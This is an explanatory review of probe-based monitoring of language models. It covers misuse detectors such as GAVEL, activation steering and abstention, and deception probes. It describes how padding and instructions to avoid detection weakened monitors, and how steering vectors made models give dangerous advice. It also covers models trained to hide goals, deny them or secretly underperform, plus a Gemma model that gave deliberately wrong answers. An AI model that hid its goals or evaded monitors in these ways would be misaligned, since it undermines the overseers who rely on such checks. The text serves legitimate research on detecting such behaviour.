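| Perspective | Google's toxicity scorer | 55% | 2% |

The tools near the bottom scored low partly because they were built for other tasks. Perspective, for example, measures toxicity, and a polite romance scam isn't toxic. Llama Guard scored close to GAVEL without being adapted to these nine categories, whereas the GAVEL team wrote rules for them and used examples of each to set thresholds.

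Comparing GAVEL with the category classifier is the best test of whether splitting a category into elements helps. On conversations related to phishing, the category classifier's false positive rate was 35%, and GAVEL's rounded to zero. However, Rozenfeld and colleagues trained the category classifier only on malicious conversations, with no harmless ones on the same subject. Google included such harmless requests when training its cyber probes, and a category classifier trained the same way might have closed much of the gap.

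But GAVEL flagged more ordinary conversations than the category classifier did. It flagged 8.8% of those from UltraChat, a public collection of chats with an assistant, and 0.8% of those from DialogueSum, a collection of everyday dialogues. The classifier flagged about 3% and 0%. The paper doesn't explain the 8.8%. One possible reason is that people often ask assistants to create content, which satisfies part of four of the nine rules. Using several rules also increases false alarms, because a match on any one rule flags the conversation. Nine rules that each wrongly flag 1% of conversations would together flag 8.6% if their errors were independent.

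### Attempts to hide the misuse

GPT-4 detected undisguised misuse about as well as GAVEL. The team then surrounded the harmful parts of each conversation with harmless text that a scammer's software could remove before a victim saw the message. GPT-4's detection rate fell from 96% to 0% for tax scams and from 98% to 55% for phishing, while GAVEL caught at least 86% of each kind of misuse.

Rozenfeld and colleagues credit this to reading activations instead of text. But GAVEL also doesn't average over the conversation, so padding can't dilute its detections. Google's probes that took a maximum didn't average either, and they raised more false alarms on long harmless prompts. The GAVEL paper doesn't report results on harmless conversations with similar padding.

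In another test, the instructions told the model running the scam that it was being monitored and should avoid detection. GAVEL's detection of tax scams fell to 71%, compared with 91% for GPT-4, but GAVEL caught at least 95% of every other kind of scam. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a current model might do better in all of these tests. None of the attacks was designed to suppress particular elements, and the team leaves such attacks to future work.

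Subtler misuse was harder to catch. In 250 conversations, a model secretly promoted a medical service while appearing to give neutral advice. A GAVEL rule that combined the concepts of healthcare, deception or promotion, and trust-building or role-playing caught 73% of them, while GPT-4 caught 24%. GAVEL also flagged one of 100 harmless conversations, and GPT-4 flagged none.

### Alarms that carry their reasons

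When a GAVEL rule fires, a reviewer can see the rule, the elements that satisfied it and the tokens where they appeared. This would help with the complaints about Claude Fable 5, whose users often couldn't tell which passage had caused a switch to a weaker model. Being able to read the rule also makes some mistakes easier to find. For example, the phishing rule quoted above uses the word "grant", but the paper's formula for it uses the element for providing something, which is a different instruction. A reader can spot this by comparing the two, but couldn't see an error in a probe's 4,096 weights.

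The reason an alarm reports is only as reliable as the detectors behind it. If the threat detector has learned to recognise urgent language instead of threats, the alarm will still report a threat, and a reviewer may trust it more because it sounds specific. In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, Mickens (2026) argues more generally that concepts named in words can fail to represent how a model computes, so security can't depend entirely on monitors of this kind.

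Overlapping elements make the reasons harder to interpret. In 54% of the conversations, several elements passed their thresholds at the same token. The team takes this as evidence that the network can recognise elements together after learning them separately. Some overlaps may be real, since flattery can build trust and create emotional closeness at the same time. But a network that confused the three would produce the same pattern, and the paper doesn't check the overlaps against token-by-token labels. The difference matters for the romance rule because one flattering sentence could satisfy two of its three conditions.

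### Sharing rules between models

Network security teams have long shared rules for Snort, which searches network traffic for signs of an attack, and YARA, which searches files for malware. In the slides for their ICLR talk, also titled *GAVEL*, Pankajakshan, Zloczower and colleagues (2026) imagine something similar for language models. A developer would copy rules from a public collection or a government standard, edit them and choose whether each one alerts someone, steers the model or stops it. The experiments tested only detection, so they don't show how well any of these actions would work.

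A small company could benefit from rules written by people who know more about fraud. The team's software can also write elements and rules from a description. On examples from three existing safety datasets, these automatically written rules caught between 76% and 98% of misuse, but the paper doesn't give their false positive rates, so these results don't show how well the rules distinguish misuse from harmless use.

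In a large collection, each rule would need to be very precise, because every added rule brings its own false alarms. Making the rules public also helps attackers. For example, an attacker who reads that the tax rule requires a threat could promise a refund instead.

The comparison with Snort is weakest when rules have to move between systems. A Snort rule works in many places because network traffic follows common standards, but language models have no common format for activations. Anyone can reuse GAVEL's examples and rules, which are plain text, but each developer has to run the examples through its own model, choose layers, train the network and set thresholds. The team did this for Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4B, and found that smaller or weaker models sometimes gave noisier signals. Each developer also has to measure the error rates again, as with any probe. Once trained,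 the network adds only 0.21 milliseconds per token to the 31.8 that Mistral-7B needs.

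## Steering the model or having it abstain when a concept is detected

Rozenfeld and colleagues suggest that a rule could steer a model instead of stopping it. To justify steering a model, or withholding answers that are probably wrong, an operator has to show that users get better answers as a result, which an accurate detector does not guarantee.

### Adding a vector to the activations

The simplest form of steering replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with

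h′ = h + αv,

where v is a concept vector and α is a number that sets the strength. If v points from casual text towards formal text, adding it at every token gives the later layers roughly what they would receive from more formal text, and the answer usually becomes more formal. The model's weights stay the same, so an operator can switch the effect off at any time.

Finding a suitable steering strength α takes trial and error. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) notes that weak steering may do nothing and strong steering can make answers incoherent. Steering in this simple form also affects every input. When the researchers steered a small model towards refusal, it even declined to name two countries that use the euro.

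### Steering only when a detector fires

To make steering selective, Lee and colleagues added a condition:

h′ = h + f(s)·αv, where f(s) = 1 if s > θ and 0 otherwise.

Here s is a detector's score and θ is its threshold. The program gets s by comparing the activations with a second concept vector c, which represents the condition. In the basic version, the score works out to

s = |h·c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖),

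which is 1 when h lies along c and 0 when the two are at right angles. For example, if h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), the score is 3/5, or 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would add αv. Once the condition holds, the program keeps adding the vector for the rest of the answer, so one false alarm at the start can distort all of it.

To find a direction for refusal, the team combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a helpful answer, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. For the condition that triggers steering, they used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts from 45 categories and the same number of ordinary instructions. They then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two groups, and for whether to steer above or below that threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, the program steered when the score at layer 7 was below 0.048.

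The table shows how often three models refused 450 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts.

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama-3.1-8B without steering refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. The steered models did about as well on this test as a model trained by its developer to refuse.

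The threshold would still be too loose for a public service, because the search chose it on data that was half harmful. If Qwen's rates held for the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful, steering would produce about 450 more correct refusals and about 220,000 wrongful ones.

The harmless test prompts were also easy, because they were everyday instructions from the same collection as the training examples. The harmless conversations in Rozenfeld and colleagues' comparison were harder, and the same method (listed there as CAST) flagged 60% of them.

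Operators can combine conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. They can also reverse a condition, so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. Lee and colleagues found that reversal worked better for subjects very different from the rest. In their tests, making a model respond only to hate speech was easier than making it respond only to requests for legal opinions.

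Steering has no obvious advantage if the aim is only to refuse. Once the detector fires, a program can block the answer, as Anthropic's system does, whereas a steered model may answer anyway. The case for steering is stronger when the aim is a change that blocking can't make, such as a different style, a more careful answer or the correction of a mistake.

### Using the same directions to detect and to steer

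In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (*Science*, February 2026), Beaglehole and colleagues extended the work from the opening section and developed a general way to find vectors for such changes. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the researchers identified and influenced 512 concepts in several open models. Finding a concept and steering towards it took less than a minute on one graphics processor, with fewer than 500 training examples.

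The nonlinear predictor that they fit to each layer is called a recursive feature machine. After a first fit, the program calculates a gradient g_i for each training example i, a list of how much the prediction would change if each activation changed slightly. It combines the gradients into

M = (1/n) Σ_i g_i g_iᵀ,

a square table of numbers that shows which directions affect the prediction most. The program then fits the predictor again, giving more weight to differences in those directions, and repeats the process a few times.

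The concept vector for the layer is the top eigenvector of M, the direction in which M is largest. Suppose the layer had only two activations and there were two examples, with gradients (2, 0) and (2, 1). The top eigenvector would be about (0.97, 0.26), so steering along it would mostly change the first activation.

To detect a concept, the program measures the activations along a few such directions at every layer, and a final classifier combines the measurements. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for detectors that use Llama-3.1-8B's activations and for two language models prompted to classify the text directly. AgentHarm contains harmful tasks for agents, and TruthGen contains truthful and untruthful answers.

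| Detector | AgentHarm | ToxicChat | TruthGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, combined by linear regression | 81.5 | 64.5 | 89.0 |
| All layers, combined by a recursive feature machine | 68.9 | 72.2 | 87.0 |
| Best single layer, recursive feature machine | 81.4 | 56.6 | 88.1 |
| Best single layer, logistic regression | 56.4 | 60.9 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, asked directly | 57.5 | 42.6 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 12.7 | 54.4 | 89.9 |

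Combining layers helped a great deal on ToxicChat but hardly at all on the other two datasets. The better way to combine layers also varied by dataset, so a developer would have to choose between the two methods using separate data. GPT-4o may have had an advantage on TruthGen because earlier OpenAI models wrote many of the answers. On ToxicChat, a model trained specifically for that dataset scored 77.2, higher than any of the general detectors.

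The steering experiments covered much more than safety. In one, the researchers asked a model to restate a Python program and steered it towards JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the translations, and the researchers ran 15 of the top-rated ones. Fourteen worked, and the other worked after someone removed an extra bracket. Vectors from principal component analysis, the method Lee and colleagues used, produced no valid translations.

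The team also steered a model between Cam Newton, the American football player, and Isaac Newton. With the Cam Newton vector, the model answered a question about Newton's birthplace with Atlanta, Georgia. Vectors from simpler methods made it confuse the two men or invent facts, such as a Newton who won basketball championships. But when the question named Cam Newton and the team steered towards Isaac Newton, even the better method's vector made the model describe Cam Newton as an English mathematician born in 1646.

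This last answer shows why steering can be risky as an automatic response. The steering took effect and the text was fluent, but the answer was false. If the model refuses instead, the user at least knows that something has happened.

The same vectors can strengthen or weaken a model's safeguards. UC San Diego reports that the researchers got models to give dangerous advice and repeat conspiracy theories about vaccines. Steering requires access to activations, so the risk is greatest with open-weight models. The researchers could not test closed models such as Claude.

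### How many concepts respond to steering

How many concepts a model can be steered towards depends heavily on details of the method. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) uses the same 512 concepts, which fall into five classes: fears, moods, areas of expertise, personas, and love of particular places. A concept counts as steerable if the model's answers reflect it.

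To find each vector, the team took 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and asked the model for its thoughts on them. For half the statements, they first told it to play someone with the relevant trait, such as a fear of marriage. They then compared the activations from the two halves. To do this, they had to choose which token to read the activations from, and the options were four formatting tokens at the end of every prompt that seem interchangeable.

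The choice of token affected which concepts could be steered. On Llama-3.1-8B, the token used in the original work made about 10% of fears steerable, while another token made 74.5% steerable. For moods, the original token did better, at 99% against 72.5%. Across all concepts, the original token made 49.3% steerable.

Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced the fixed choice of token with a rule that selects, at each layer, the token that attends most to the instruction to play the character. This alone raised the share of steerable concepts to 78.2%. They then used the same attention values as graded training labels and steered only the layers where attention to the instruction was unusually high, which raised the share to about 95%.

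These results show that steering may fail because the vector was badly chosen. They don't show that steering can correct a model's mistakes, because when asked, a language model can easily play someone who fears marriage. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, a 2024 study, found that vectors carry over better to new prompts when the model already behaves similarly on the original prompts and the new ones. This is a problem for safety, where the goal is often to produce behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

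Evidence on larger models is also mixed. Beaglehole and colleagues found newer and larger models more steerable. But *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, reports that when models were steered toward a wrong answer to a factual question, the larger ones became incoherent before they gave one. The post used only a few questions, and its method may have been poor. Both findings could still be right if larger models adopt a style more readily but are harder to push into a particular false statement.

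### Hazards that the probe found and the model missed

Correcting a mistake is a harder test than changing a style, and failure can have serious consequences. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this with a model used to classify medical messages by whether the patient needed urgent action. Physicians judged that 144 of the 400 cases contained a hazard, such as a dangerous combination of drugs.

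Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, recommended urgent action in 65 of the 144 hazard cases (45.1%). A linear probe on its activations distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract 45.1% from 98.2% and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model represents internally and what it does.

The subtraction mixes two different measures, an AUROC and a share of hazards caught. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified about 96% of the cases correctly and the model about 70%, a gap of 26 points. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because the team searched the answers for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the share of hazards that the model caught to 72.9%.

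The probe may also have benefited from how the dataset was built. A physician wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards, and the other half were real patient messages, mostly harmless. A classifier that recognised only the source, and called every physician-written case hazardous, would be right 80% of the time. The probe's AUROC was already 0.96 at the first layer tested, where activations still depend heavily on individual words. Some of the probe's performance may therefore come from differences in writing style rather than medical knowledge.

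Even so, the model missed more than a quarter of the hazards by the more generous count. The team tried four ways to correct the missed cases.

The first method used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named concepts that an operator can set by hand. For the second, Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's activations, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and set the top 20 to levels typical of hazards the model had caught. The other two methods added a scaled vector to Qwen's activations (h + αv). The vector's direction was the average difference between activations for hazards the model had caught and those it had missed. They call one method activation patching and the other truthfulness separator steering, but the two are essentially the same operation at neighbouring layers.

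| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| *Steerling-8B* | | |
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Hazard concepts set to high values from correct detections | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| *Qwen 2.5 7B* | | |
| Sparse autoencoder entries | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
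| Activation patching, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness separator, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness separator, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random vector, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random vector, α = 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

On Steerling-8B, changing the hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones. Setting the hazard concepts to zero fixed 17 missed hazards, even though it should, if anything, have made the model miss more. This is probably because any disturbance changes some of the answers, some for the better.

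Using the sparse autoencoder changed nothing, but neither did a control with random entries. The test therefore can't show whether the method chose the wrong entries or made too small a change to affect any answer.

Strong steering with the vector did better than chance. At α = 10, it fixed 19 missed hazards and broke four correct detections, which would raise the number caught from 65 to 80, or 56%. However, 60 of the original 79 misses remained. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the team calculated the vector from the same cases they tested it on.

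It is also incomplete, because the comparison covers only hazardous cases. A vector that made the model recommend urgent care more often would fix many misses and lose few correct detections, but it would also send healthy people to hospital. Only the 256 harmless cases could reveal this problem.

### Why a detector's direction may not change the answer

A probe detects whether activations differ between cases with and without a concept, but steering needs a direction that affects what the model writes. If the detector's score is w·h + b, adding αv to the activations h changes the score by α(w·v). Suppose that, for small changes, the model's tendency to recommend urgent action depends on a different combination of activations, u·h. Steering then changes this tendency by α(u·v), which can be zero even when w·v is large.

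Suppose a model has two activations. The first is high when a message contains a hazard, but the model recommends urgent action only if the second is above zero. If a hazardous message produces activations (3, −1), a probe that reads the first activation detects the hazard, but the model fails to recommend urgent action. A steering vector taken from the probe would change only the first activation. Adding 2 to that activation gives (5, −1), which raises the probe's score but leaves the advice unchanged. Adding 2 to the second activation instead gives (3, 1), so the model recommends urgent action.

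Basu and colleagues similarly compared two directions in Qwen, one that separated hazardous from harmless cases and one that separated caught from missed hazards. Their cosine similarity was 0.50, an angle of 60 degrees, so the two overlap, but moving along the first is an inefficient way to move along the second.

Beaglehole and colleagues found it surprising that directions that detect a concept can also steer a model. English and Chinese are easy to tell apart because their characters differ, and there is no obvious reason why the direction that distinguishes them should also make a model translate. In their experiments it often did, but they describe the connection between detection and steering as an open question.

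Other parts of the model can also undo a change. Each layer adds its results to those of earlier layers, so the same information may be present in several places, and later layers can still use whatever the software left unchanged. Basu and colleagues give this as the reason the sparse autoencoder had no effect, and suggest steering several layers at once. Steerling-8B had a different problem. Its hazard concepts averaged 0.053 in the cases it caught and 0.051 in those it missed, so there was almost no difference to correct.

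Sometimes giving the model an instruction is easier than changing its activations. *AxBench*, a comparison of ways to steer two small Gemma models, found that prompting worked better than every other method it tested. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes *AxBench*'s low ranking of sparse autoencoders. Lee and colleagues had found conditional steering better than prompting in most of their tests of keeping a model to one subject. The best method may depend on the task, but when a detector fires, an operator can easily try adding a sentence such as "check for drug interactions" before changing any activations.

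Operators can also leave the model's answer unchanged and use the detector as a warning, as Basu and colleagues suggest. In the real patient messages, 6% contained a hazard. If a probe caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, about 55% of the messages it flagged would contain a hazard. The probe would first have to perform this well on real messages alone. The program could also send a nurse only the messages where the probe reports a hazard and the model's answer doesn't, so the nurse wouldn't have to read those the model had already caught.

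Steering may also become less reliable if models can detect it. In November 2025, researchers reported that further training can teach a model to notice when someone has steered it. An operator can't assume that a steering vector tested on one version of a model will have the same effect on a version that can detect steering.

### Withholding an answer that is probably wrong

Abstention doesn't require finding the right steering direction, because the program only has to recognise a probable mistake, not correct it. One common mistake is a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented entities, such as people who don't exist, while a model is still writing.

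The probe gives each token a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. Taking the maximum is fairly safe here because an entity has only a few tokens, unlike Google's million-token prompts.

Entities are convenient units for this purpose. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), which replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, points out that they have clear boundaries. To check a whole claim, a program often has to wait for the end of the sentence. But a detector of invented entities isn't designed to find false sentences in which every name is real.

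Obeso and colleagues label an entity as hallucinated if the evidence doesn't support it or if there is too little information to tell. The second group may include true but obscure facts. A probe trained on these labels can learn to flag whatever is hard to confirm, so a system that abstains whenever the probe flags something might withhold correct answers about little-known people more often than about famous ones.

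The simplest version of the detector is a linear probe on one layer, which leaves the model unchanged. The team also tried adding small trainable parts, called LoRA adapters, to the earlier layers. These let training adjust the activations to suit the detector, but they also change the model, so the developer has to check that its answers haven't become worse.

The threshold determines how many questions the system answers and how often its answers are right. The table uses invented figures for a model that would answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly. The three thresholds are roughly consistent with a detector that has an AUROC of 0.88.

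| Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld | Questions answered | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| High | 50% | 5% | 68% | 56% |
| Medium | 80% | 20% | 44% | 73% |
| Low | 95% | 50% | 23% | 87% |

As the threshold falls, the figures in the last column steadily improve, but the number of correct answers drops from 400 to 200, and the system ends up leaving more than three quarters of the questions unanswered. A developer who reports accuracy also has to report the share of questions answered, because a system can reach very high accuracy by answering only the easiest ones.

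The best threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. For someone who is looking for ideas and will check them anyway, k might be 0.25, and the high threshold gives the best total, 305 points. If k is 1, the medium threshold is best, with 200 points. For a question about a dose of medicine, k might be 3, and only the low threshold gives a positive total, 110 points.

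In general, answering is better than abstaining when the probability that the answer is correct exceeds k/(1 + k), or 75% for k = 3. This is the rule from the opening section in another form. The operator needs a calibrated score to apply this rule directly. If the score only ranks answers well, the operator can try several thresholds on labelled questions, as in the table, and choose the one with the highest total.

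In a long answer, it would make more sense to mark or leave out a doubtful detail than to withhold the whole answer. If a biography contains 40 correct names, dates and places, and the probe wrongly flags each with a probability of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%, assuming the errors are independent. Withholding the biography after any flag would therefore block most accurate biographies of this length. To mark or remove a detail before the user sees it, the program would have to hold it back until the model had finished writing it, a delay of a few tokens.

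## Deception probes and the difficulty of testing a detector

When a hallucination probe flags a name as invented, someone can check the probe by looking the name up. A deception probe is harder to check, because whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. They argue that nobody yet has the clearly labelled examples needed to test a detector of it.

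Here, a model "believes" a statement to the extent that assuming it does helps predict what the model will do.

### The Apollo probe

In early 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research presented a deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt it at Britain's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026). Each training example combines an instruction to be honest or deceptive with a statement of fact, cut off five words before the end. A linear probe on one layer learns to tell from the last five tokens which instruction the model received. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which also reproduces the probe's results on Llama 3.3 70B, notes that the statements are all true, which means the training data contain instructions to deceive but no lies.

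An answer's score is the average of the probe's output over the answer's tokens. The team set the threshold using answers to Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions, aiming for a 1% false positive rate. In one test scenario, a model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip against company policy, its boss asks whether it had inside information, which gives it a chance to lie.

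The Apollo team reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by repeating an apparent discrepancy between the released code and the described method. The described method averages the token scores within each answer and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of answers exceed. The code instead pools the tokens from all the answers and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of tokens exceed. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

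Pooling tokens across answers can set a threshold too low. Suppose the goal is to flag 1% of harmless answers. Of 100 such answers, 98 have 500 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have ten tokens each, all scoring 3. A threshold just above 0 would flag far less than 1% of the tokens (0.04%) but 2% of the answers, twice the intended share.

The corrected probe would still catch most lies in these tests, but it would miss more than one in four instead of one in 25. The result also concerns Llama 3.3 70B, which newer models have long overtaken. Cooney and colleagues cite a capability index that ranks it below a recent Qwen model with only two billion parameters.

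### False statements, role-play and deception

A model can output a false statement without trying to mislead anyone. It may be mistaken, following a habit it learned in training, or playing a part.

Smith and colleagues compare habits to animal behavior. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum, because it has learned to respond to a name and need not expect Alice to believe anything in particular. A detector of strategic deception that doesn't flag this model may therefore be working correctly.

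Researchers can test whether a behaviour is deceptive or just a learned habit by changing what the other party knows. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then run out and play. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Researchers can run similar experiments on language models, but they need to investigate each behaviour separately.

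Researchers often use role-play to get examples of lying, but a model playing a role may not be trying to deceive anyone. One prompt in MASK, a public test of honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. The President asks whether everything is secure, and the agent has reason to hide a recent incident. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but Gemini may have been writing fiction that it expected the reader to recognize as fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading test has the same ambiguity, since the model is playing a bot called Alpha.

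A prompt may also change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt may really have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its wrong answers were honest.

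Clear examples of deception by language models are scarce because researchers are unsure of both a model's beliefs and its goals. With an animal, they usually infer beliefs from its actions and its likely goals, such as finding food. A chatbot also only writes, so it takes no separate action that could contradict its words. An agent gives better evidence because it may edit a file and then deny it. But such behaviour could still be a habit from training, and current models may not deceive strategically at all unless a researcher sets up the situation.

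Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a written plan to mislead the user makes a lie much easier to label. However, a test set labelled this way includes only lies that the model mentioned in its reasoning, so it can't be used to test whether a probe would detect unmentioned lies, where a probe would be most useful.

Researchers can also choose the simpler target of statements the model believes are false, whatever their purpose. They then have to establish what the model believes, but not what it intends. This target excludes deception through true but misleading statements.

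### Results on broader tests

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) uses this simpler target. It includes prompted lies and lies that come from further training. According to Cooney and colleagues, the Apollo probe had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of the benchmark's settings. *AgentDecept* (2026), another test of deception, summarises the benchmark and its follow-up as showing that detectors' performance varies with the setting and the type of lie.

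A detector's bad results can be as hard to interpret as its good ones, because a model may give a false answer without really trying to deceive anyone. In an early version of one Liars' Bench dataset, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands only a letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan, so it hardly tried to make anyone believe the answer. The benchmark's developers have since revised the dataset.

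Cooney and colleagues wanted lies with better evidence that the model believes something other than what it says, so they trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. All 13 mention their secret in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One kind treats the user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. To test whether this belief extended beyond the training questions, the researchers gave these models tasks such as translating a sentence into French, where word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The versions based on Qwen 3.6 used the gender they were trained to assume in 78% of such cases on average, compared with 49% for a similar model from Liars' Bench.

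The table compares three detectors on these models and on lies that other models told because a prompt induced them to.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 85% | 52% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier of yes/no answers to 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.62 |

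The Apollo probe was barely more accurate than guessing on lies that models had been trained to tell, yet it scored a lie higher than an honest answer about three quarters of the time. Part of the failure therefore came from the threshold, which was set using ordinary Alpaca instructions and suited these conversations badly.

The two probes failed for different reasons. When the researchers put the gender secret in a prompt instead of training it into the model, the Apollo probe still performed poorly, so it apparently couldn't detect this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe reached 85%, which suggests that training had made the lie harder for it to detect.

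GPT-5.5 Pro, prompted to read the reasoning and the answer, reached 82% on the trained lies. It had an advantage because the team kept only answers whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. Across 31 models, detection of prompted lies improved with the model's capability, so there is no sign that probes stop working on capable models. But Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, such as a claim that there is at least a 95% chance it doesn't believe it has a particular goal. They think detectors could more plausibly contribute to an audit that also uses other evidence.

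### Three explanations for a high score

A probe may give a deceptive answer a high score because the model believes the answer is false. It may instead respond to something that often accompanies lies, such as a topic, a style or an instruction to deceive. It may also respond to signs of a test, since researchers usually stage the lies and take the honest answers from ordinary conversations.

The table shows how three imaginary probes, each sensitive to only one of these things, would score five kinds of answer.

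| Answer | Detects lies | Detects instructions to deceive | Detects tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie in a staged test, with an instruction to deceive | high | high | high |
| Honest answer in a staged test, despite such an instruction | low | high | high |
| Honest answer in a staged test, no such instruction | low | low | high |
| Lie in an ordinary conversation, no such instruction | high | low | low |
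| Honest answer in an ordinary conversation | low | low | low |

All three probes would get a perfect AUROC on a dataset that contains only the kinds of answer in the top and bottom rows, so the other rows are needed to tell the probes apart. Researchers would also have to write lies and honest answers in the same range of styles to rule out that a probe is detecting style.

Direct evidence shows that some probes learn to detect something other than deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained only on neutrally worded pairs failed after trivial changes to the text. Adding examples in four styles to the training data made the probes work on unfamiliar styles, but they still detected that the prompt called for deception, whether or not the model carried it out. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained to recognise deceptive instructions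 did not consistently score a model's lies in a game higher than its honest answers.

Such a probe can still be useful. An alarm that a model is working under instructions to deceive could justify checking who wrote those instructions, but it would be a poor reason to tell a user that a particular answer is a lie.

### The same denial, true and false

The most favourable results so far come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The team, at the research group FAR.AI, assembled 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether they contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier, and trained probes on up to about 153,000 of them. They made about three quarters of the transcripts by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes or no reply to an existing conversation. "No" is a lie if the earlier answer was honest, and "yes" is a lie if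 it was deceptive, so neither the reply nor the earlier answer is enough on its own to predict the label.

To score a new answer, the team often runs the model twice, once with "Yes" after such a question and once with "No", and takes the difference between the two probe scores. This cancels any effect that raises both scores equally. For example, if an artificial scenario adds 2 points to each score, the difference stays the same.

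The team then interrogated eight versions of Qwen 3.6 27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues. In one comparison, two versions denied having the same goal, but only one had it. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not tell which denial was false. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

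Both versions of the model gave the same denial to the same question, so the topic, the style and the signs of a test can't explain this result. But the versions had different weights, so the probe might have detected a trace of the training. An experiment on a single version makes that less likely. The team had trained it to recommend Bird Labs, an invented cloud company, to business customers but to behave normally towards users of the free service. The probe flagged 94% of its denials of this goal when a business customer asked, but only 2% when a free user asked.

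Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest this may be because the model "believed" in the goal only when dealing with business customers. But the probe may instead detect that a hidden goal is active. The published comparison covers only cases where the model denied the goal. A test in which it truthfully admitted the goal would help distinguish these explanations, because the goal would be active but the model would not be lying.

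The probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight versions, and just above 0.8 on two others. On the last, which secretly does badly at maths, the AUROC was 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. The team argues that without the example, the model may not believe it has the goal. Further checks supported this, but it is hard to prove that such a probe has failed, because any miss might mean that the model lacked the belief.

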